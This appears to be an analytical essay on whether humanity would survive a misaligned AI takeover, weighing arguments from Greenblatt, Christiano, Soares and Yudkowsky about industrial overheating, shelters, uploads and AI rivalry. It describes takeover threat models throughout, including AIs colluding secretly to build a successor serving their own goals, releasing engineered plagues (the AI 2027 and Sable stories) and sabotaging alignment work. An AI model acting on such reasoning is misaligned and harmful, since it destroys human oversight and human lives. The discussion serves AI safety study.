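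Most of the disagreement is over the 85% estimate. One reader, commenting under the Redwood Research notes, thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and attributed most of that chance to dealings with aliens. If a small motive were insufficient a fifth of the time, that reader's estimate would imply only an 8–12% chance of a sufficient motive. No AI has taken over, so neither estimate is based on data from such cases.

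According to Greenblatt, a small motive might fail because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or never acts on so minor a priority.

Even a mildly impatient AI would lose much more from delay. If it discounted the future at 3% a year, an ordinary rate in human finance, postponing all its plans by a month would lose it about a quarter of a percent of their value, which is 150 million times the loss from receding galaxies. The argument that delay loses little therefore works only for an extremely patient AI. Greenblatt replied that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from taking over, particularly if a takeover were slow, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people beforehand. That makes an impatient AI less likely to take over, but it would not help people if one did.

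The third way is familiar from human organisations, which rarely do a good job on very minor goals that need very few resources and have little to do with their main work. Greenblatt thought AIs carrying out a vast industrial expansion might attend to such details better, and that this kind of neglect was plausible but unlikely.

### Earth, shelters or digital copies

Besides sparing Earth and moving people into shelters, Greenblatt considered scanning people's brains and running them as software, which would lose the AI fewer resources. The table gives his estimates of these losses, except that the figure for shelters comes from applying Ord's rate to a one-month delay.

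| What the AI preserves | What may happen to Earth | Cost as a share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a livable planet | It escapes catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth |
| People in shelters | The oceans boil and the biosphere dies | About one part in 60 billion |
| People as digital copies | The oceans boil and the biosphere dies | About a trillionth, possibly less |

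A motive just strong enough to save people might therefore not save the oceans.

Running the shelters would take little of an AI's energy. Most of it would go into growing food, since people could not farm outdoors. If crops turn about 1% of the light they receive into food, a person who needs 100 watts of food energy requires 10 kilowatts of lamplight. Eight billion people would need about four times present world energy use. Pumping the heat out of the shelters into air at 100 °C would add at least a quarter to that. The total is about half a percent of what an industry would use at a thousand times present world energy use.

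The main drawback is the time needed to build the shelters and move people into them. Greenblatt's estimate of under a month assumes that AI and industry are developing quickly. If industry grew more slowly, the work would take longer, but the AI would also have more time to do it before the heat became lethal. It could keep expanding in the meantime.

Once people were safe, supporting them in the long term would hardly matter to the AI. About three galaxies pass out of reach each year. If each has a hundred billion stars, roughly as many as the Milky Way, the AI would lose access to 25 billion stars by waiting a month. Greenblatt noted that giving people a whole star later would be a negligible loss by comparison, provided the AI had no special need for nearby resources.

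Digital copies might not take fewer resources than shelters. In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt said that rounding people up for scanning would cause about as much delay as moving them into shelters, and that shelters might take anywhere from the same resources to a thousand times as many. An AI that cared at all about what people wanted might well choose shelters.

Another question is whether being copied counts as surviving. Greenblatt counts an upload as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection. Soares thinks most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies, even if the AI kept a scan of their brains and ran it later. Another reader worried about a case in between, where an AI leaves people to choose between dying, living in a bare shelter and enjoying a far richer life as software. Many would choose the software, but it is doubtful that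 they would be consenting freely under those conditions.

An AI might also store the copies and never run them. Greenblatt agrees that this would amount to death. But he expects that an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, because running some of them would use almost no resources on a cosmic scale.

### Whether slight caring would keep people alive

The supplement repeats Yudkowsky's point about Arnault, that being able to afford something is no reason to pay for it. Its examples are that hardly anyone would bother to keep a pile of forty-one stones at home or feed the nearest anthill. But Christiano and Greenblatt don't argue that an AI would spare people merely because doing so would take few of its resources. Greenblatt says that if the AIs had effectively all power, no interest in people and no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product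 of industrial expansion. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over how likely it is that the AIs would have no reason to spare people.

Soares also doubts that a weak preference about people would keep them alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In his reply to Christiano's comment, he granted that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it, perhaps to stop wild animals from suffering or to suit their own tastes.

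Soares thinks that even an AI that wanted to give people what they want could harm them, because there are so many ways to interpret that aim. It might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived them. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. People might also agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

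Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. He argued that if people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would stop and try something else. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of what the creatures would want on reflection to avoid killing them. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them, rather than kill them all.

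They also disagreed about what we can infer about other minds from humans. Christiano pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Yudkowsky answered that human kindness grew out of many accidents of evolution, such as living among relatives and needing to trade favours. Christiano thinks a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would have causes of their own. AI training, for example, rewards models for pleasing people and for imitating human writing.

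Soares does not think that a language model's ability to predict how a caring person would sound shows that it cares about people. Christiano conceded that training could remove kindness from an AI if it went on long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. The behaviour of today's models therefore gives some reason to think an AI could care slightly about people, but it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want after long reflection.

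### A billionth is still a galaxy

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that an AI which cares slightly about people need not spend a slight share of its resources on them. Suppose sparing Earth costs a billionth of everything the AI could reach, and that this is one galaxy. A galaxy is still an enormous amount to give up, whatever share of the total it is. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not put 1% of the fruit budget into apples, but buys only peaches. (By the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach, one galaxy corresponds to about four months' delay, and a billionth of the total is closer to fifteen galaxies.)

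The reader who put the chance of slight caring at 10–15% also gave an example under the Redwood Research notes, in which an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for the AI as losing eight million stars. The reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive. But if delay lost it three galaxies a year, it would lose eight million stars in about a quarter of an hour, so by its own values it would not wait a month.

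Greenblatt's answer was that there are two kinds of slight caring. An agent might be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people however rich it turned out to be. It might instead place a fixed value on people, which a large enough prize would always outweigh. For an AI that places a fixed value h on people's survival and a value v on each star, the condition for waiting is

h > v × N × c

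where N is the number of stars within reach and c is the share of them lost through the delay. The right-hand side grows with the size of the universe. An AI that sets aside a fixed share s of its resources needs only s > c, and the size of the universe drops out.

Greenblatt finds the fixed share natural and thinks people often behave in a similar way. He wrote that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He thinks an AI might likewise respect the wishes of intelligent beings who already exist. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favour people, who merely happen to be using some of it first.

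The commenter agreed that this kind of caring describes some people well but thought it a poor fit for an agent shaped by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for what it achieves. Others added that respect for existing minds is a narrow target, and that if developers could expect to hit it by default, alignment would already be mostly solved. Greenblatt replied that he expects only a weak form of this respect by default, far less than developers want from an aligned AI.

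Two of the commenter's further points apply even to an AI that cares about people in the right way. First, a slight preference may not survive a long plan. If an AI had to choose to spare people at each of fifty steps and did so 90% of the time, it would spare them throughout the plan only about once in two hundred attempts. Second, if small preferences matter, the AI may have others about Earth that conflict with people's survival, such as making the planet as beautiful or as productive as possible. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive takes few resources, even for an AI that uses Earth for something else. Shelters make that answer plausible, but only for an AI that wants people as well as a rebuilt planet.

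### When rivals make days valuable

The argument that AIs would lose little by waiting rests on comparing that loss with everything they could reach together. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In such a war, each AI would care about its own share, and a few days' head start could win one side much more of the total.

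How much a single AI loses by pausing depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every three weeks, a three-day pause gives a rival a 10% lead. If it doubles every 1.2 years, a one-month pause loses 5%, which might still decide a close war. An AI that valued people's lives at a millionth of its resources would give up one part in 60 billion of those resources to save them, but not 5%.

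A rival would also make it pointless for one AI to stop heating Earth on its own. All factories on Earth warm the same air and sea, so if one AI shut its factories down, the other could expand and add the same amount of heat. The first AI would fall behind its rival, and people would still face the heat. Shelters would be more useful, because one AI could build them without its rival's agreement, although it would then have to defend them.

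Soares did not expect long fights over resources because he suspected that a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would have no rival forcing it to hurry, and the outcome would depend on whether it cares about humans at all. He and Christiano therefore disagree about why an AI would heat Earth to gain so little time.

One forum participant expects that AIs would have stopped fighting by the time they could boil the oceans, because they would be much better at negotiating and making binding promises. War would waste resources that they could divide instead. Heat would also be fairly easy to regulate by treaty, since satellites could measure the infrared from each side's factories and show who was breaking the limit.

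But the heat would become lethal to people on the surface well before the oceans boiled, so AIs could make peace in time to prevent the boiling but too late to save those people. The AIs could also sign a treaty that divided the Solar System among themselves and ignored humanity.

If the AIs made peace early, even one that cared slightly about people would be valuable to them. If that AI controlled 1% of all resources, it could compensate the other AIs for a month's delay by giving them about one part in 600 million of what it owned.

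## The objection that people would die of something else first

Critics who argue about spaceflight or saved time usually assume that people will still be alive when Earth starts to overheat, which may be wrong. An AI might kill people deliberately while its industry is still small, to gain or keep power. Industrial growth might also kill them by accident, through hunger or some other damage far milder than boiling oceans.

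Whether people would die of something else before the heat killed them depends on how fast industry grows. An AI that killed everyone before machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories would soon lose its own computers. An economy that no longer needs people could be about the size of today's, which would leave about ten doublings before its heat became lethal. If each doubling took a year or more, the AI would have many chances to kill people on purpose, and people would have time to starve. At an hour per doubling, the heat would become lethal in about ten hours, before anyone could starve, so it could well kill people first.

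### Reasons to kill people early

A forum writer who disagreed with Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thinks people are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them. For that to happen, the AI would have to take away all their power almost at once. It would also have to care about people just enough to choose a bloodless takeover, which would probably be harder to carry out, but not enough to mind killing billions by accident afterwards. The writer thinks it more likely that people would resist desperately once they saw the oceans were going to boil. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

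The same writer gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, the writer expects about 89% of people to die. That figure is consistent with all takeovers falling in the first two groups and those in the second killing half of humanity on average. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers possible. If such takeovers made up ten of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 70%.

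The writer expects few outcomes between a low death toll and extinction, as with airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, when deaths rise suddenly. But an airliner's passengers all suffer the same impact, whereas someone trying to exterminate humanity has to reach every island and bunker. Because everyone breathes the same air, the comparison suits an overheated planet better than a war.

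Soares argued that even if nobody resisted, an AI might still strike to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. He thought taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them forever while they looked for ways around the surveillance.

Christiano disagreed, at least about very powerful AIs. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make sure people almost never caused it serious trouble. He estimated that this would take far less than a trillionth of its resources and leave a risk of far less than one in a billion. Another commenter thought several superintelligent police for every human would not use much more energy than the humans themselves.

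These replies are convincing for an AI that already has a large industry, but a new AI that is still fighting for control can't spare the resources to police everyone. Suppose that leaving people alive raises its chance of losing by one in a thousand. Sparing them would reduce its expected gain by a thousandth of everything it hopes for, about 60 million times the loss from waiting a month to protect them from industrial growth. An AI that cares about people only slightly might be willing to wait the month but still kill them during the takeover. Greenblatt agrees that a tiny motive to spare people would do little to prevent deaths at that stage. He adds that an AI might also have practical reasons to kill fewer people, such as keeping human allies for a while.

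### Disease before heat in two stories

In two well-known stories about AI takeover, the AI deliberately kills people with disease. AI 2027, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario of AI development with two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves their goals rather than their makers'. By early 2030 its robot economy has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels.

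Eventually people get too much in the AI's way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

By this point people are no threat to Consensus-1, which kills them because it wants the space they occupy. Pollution is already a problem, but nobody dies from heat, which is physically reasonable for an industry that runs on solar panels. Covering a tenth of the planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by only about 3 K, based on the planet's energy balance.

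The disease comes much earlier in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, as summarized in SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable is not yet superintelligent, and it can't sabotage the military laboratories that might build a rival. To weaken people without losing the workers who keep its computers running, it designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and, about a month later, causes up to 12 kinds of cancer. Patients need individual treatments designed by an AI, so Sable can choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The cancers later return, and robots take over the work of the dead.

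Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree that something else would kill people first. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory, and only then builds the fusion plants that overheat Earth, when the human population is already dwindling. Yudkowsky and Soares think the superintelligence would probably kill the remaining people outright. If it didn't, they say, people might die from the heat, from solar collectors that destroy crops, or from a Dyson swarm that blocks the Sun. Johnson leaves the deliberate killing out of his retelling and says that the endgame isn't a coordinated strike.

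Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict the plague in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain in the book's online supplement (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*) that they chose an especially slow story so that readers could follow it. Sable, the AI in the story, could plausibly have gone straight from its first training run to superintelligence, skipping the years of disease. Most people would then still be alive when the factories started to multiply. In the book, these factories may double as often as once an hour. If the whole industry grew at that rate, it could warm the air by 12 K about half a day after passing a hundred times present energy use, which would leave an AI little time to kill people some other way first.

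### Greenblatt's three routes

Greenblatt divides the deaths that might follow an AI takeover into three routes and estimates how likely each is to cause extinction.

| Route | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
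| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All three together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

These are all rough personal guesses that assume a takeover happens. Greenblatt says that moving the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what anyone does, because losing control of the future would be terrible either way. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance of extinction at about one in three, but later decided that this was notably too high.

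Greenblatt attributes more than half of the risk of extinction to industrial expansion, so he seems to reject the idea that something else would usually come first. But this category is much broader than overheating, since it also includes stripping the biosphere for fuel and materials, taking Earth apart, and killing people who are slightly in the way. The ending of AI 2027 could belong there, even though the AI kills everyone deliberately. Greenblatt does not say how much of the 15% he assigns to heat, and it could be a small part.

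### What people would lose first

Industry could also kill everyone by accident without making Earth very hot. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots gradually take over work, business and politics. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People can no longer compete for the remaining food, and in some regions pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people. The robots kill some violent protesters, but most people starve.

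Farmland could disappear surprisingly early. Covering the world's roughly 16 million square kilometres of cropland with solar panels, at a reasonable average of 40 watts per square metre, would supply about thirty times present energy use. Even perfectly black panels would warm Earth by only about 1 K. Deserts are sunnier, so an AI would probably build there first, but it would have no reason to spare farmland. A fusion-powered industry would need much less land and might leave most farms alone until the climate ruined them.

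Warming would harm crops long before it killed many people directly. For each degree of global warming, maize yields fall by about 7% and wheat yields by about 6% if farmers don't adapt. At 6 K of warming, simple multiplication gives losses of around 40%, and the true losses would probably be worse, because some crops fail abruptly. Rice flowers, for instance, often produce no grain if they open at temperatures above about 35 °C. The world stores about four months' supply of cereals, so a single bad year everywhere would cause famine.

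How much heat a person can survive depends on humidity as well as temperature. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, accounts for both and shows how far sweating can cool the body. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would die within hours. In laboratory tests on young adults in humid air, body temperature began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. With 12 K of global warming, most of the places people now live would sometimes pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C.

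Air would probably stay breathable for longer. Burning every living thing would use only about 0.1% of the atmosphere's oxygen. Even if an AI deliberately removed oxygen to prevent rust, removing half of it with today's methods would use the entire output of an industry a thousand times its present size for about eight months. Sea-level air would then hold about as much oxygen as air at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent settlement. Poisonous emissions could make the air deadly much sooner in some places.

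The table lists these losses in roughly the order they would occur. The rows that depend on temperature use the simple energy balance, which leaves out water vapour, so those losses would come sooner than shown.

| What people lose | Industry's energy use, as a multiple of today's | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | About 30 | The AI covers all of it with solar panels |
| Reliable harvests | About 500, possibly less | 6 K of warming |
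| Safe temperatures in most inhabited regions | About 1,100 | 12 K of warming |
| Breathable air | 1,000 or more | The AI removes the oxygen |
| Any place to live outdoors | Between 1,100 and 4,500 | Up to 42 K of warming |
| The oceans | At least 1,500 | Thousands of years near that level, or less time at far higher power |

If industry grows over years, whether powered by sunlight or fusion, people would starve before the heat killed them. If industry doubles within hours or days, the heat could kill them first, because people can live for weeks without food but only hours in extreme humid heat. In either case, they would die before the oceans boiled.

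### Whether shelters would help

People in shelters with stored food and cooling could escape both hunger and heat. Ten thousand people eat about 2,200 tonnes of dry food a year, so a ten-year supply would fit in a few large warehouses. If the AI's industry left Earth within a few years, some of the people in the shelters might come out alive once the surface had cooled.

A permanent shelter is much harder to build. Growing food for ten thousand people indoors takes at least 100 million watts of lamplight, which requires a power station and produces a steady stream of waste heat. An AI could easily find such a place. It might want the shelter's materials, or want to stop the people inside from building something that could threaten it.

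*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page written for newcomers to AI safety, points out that even survivors whom nobody considered a threat would have to live with the side effects of the AI's growth. Unlike a nuclear explosion or a pandemic, an expanding industry would not end on its own, and it might keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. If it took Earth apart, it would destroy the survivors' shelters too.

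Shelters that people build themselves could therefore save some of them from a short heating period, as long as the AI ignored them. These shelters would not help against the drones in AI 2027. Greenblatt's shelters differ because the AI provides them, so it must already want people to live.

### Cause of death and the chance of survival

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios by intent rather than by what physically kills people. They call an event that kills all or almost all humans an "omnicide" and classify it with a decision tree. If nobody meant to kill, the event is unintentional. Otherwise, they check whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, in that order. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first one it matches.

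Overheating by an indifferent AI belongs in the first category, along with the loss of farmland. The plague in AI 2027 belongs in the last. The Sable story is harder to place. Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional if someone means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result. Sable's plague was meant to kill only some people, but if the heat later killed the survivors, their deaths would not result from the plague.

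The order of the categories is only a rule for sorting, and does not show which kind of death is most likely or would happen first. Critch and Tsimerman point out, though, that people survive only if they prevent all five. Showing that heat would not kill everyone removes one scenario from the first category and leaves the other four categories unchanged.

The objection is therefore a strong argument that heat would not be the cause of death, particularly if industry takes years to grow, but it gives little reason to expect survival. In one respect it makes survival less likely, because an AI that cares slightly about people might protect them from its factories and still kill them to win a war. It gives grounds for hope only if people could defeat an early attack. An AI that has to attack while people still control armies and power grids might lose, and then the overheating would never happen.

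### Which defences make sense

The likely cause of death affects what to prepare for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders it asked about their worst fear named a killer pathogen, though they meant one made by a person with an AI's help. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) treats such misuse separately from loss of control over AI. Some defences would help in both cases, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of new diseases, faster vaccine production and better air filters.

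People disagree about how well these defenses would work against a superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the plague in the AI 2027 scenario is far from certain to succeed. He objects that the AI has technology far beyond today's while the people defending themselves do not. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

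In the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although the leading company believes it has. If a few academics later worked out how to align a human-level AI, they would be too late, and the more powerful AIs might sabotage their work. Buterin's defences therefore depend on people having AIs they can trust before the takeover.

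These defences are better suited to weaker AIs. Greenblatt expects that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that measures which don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths.

Limits on waste heat would come too late, because in both stories people lose the power to enforce them long before industry is large enough to warm Earth noticeably.
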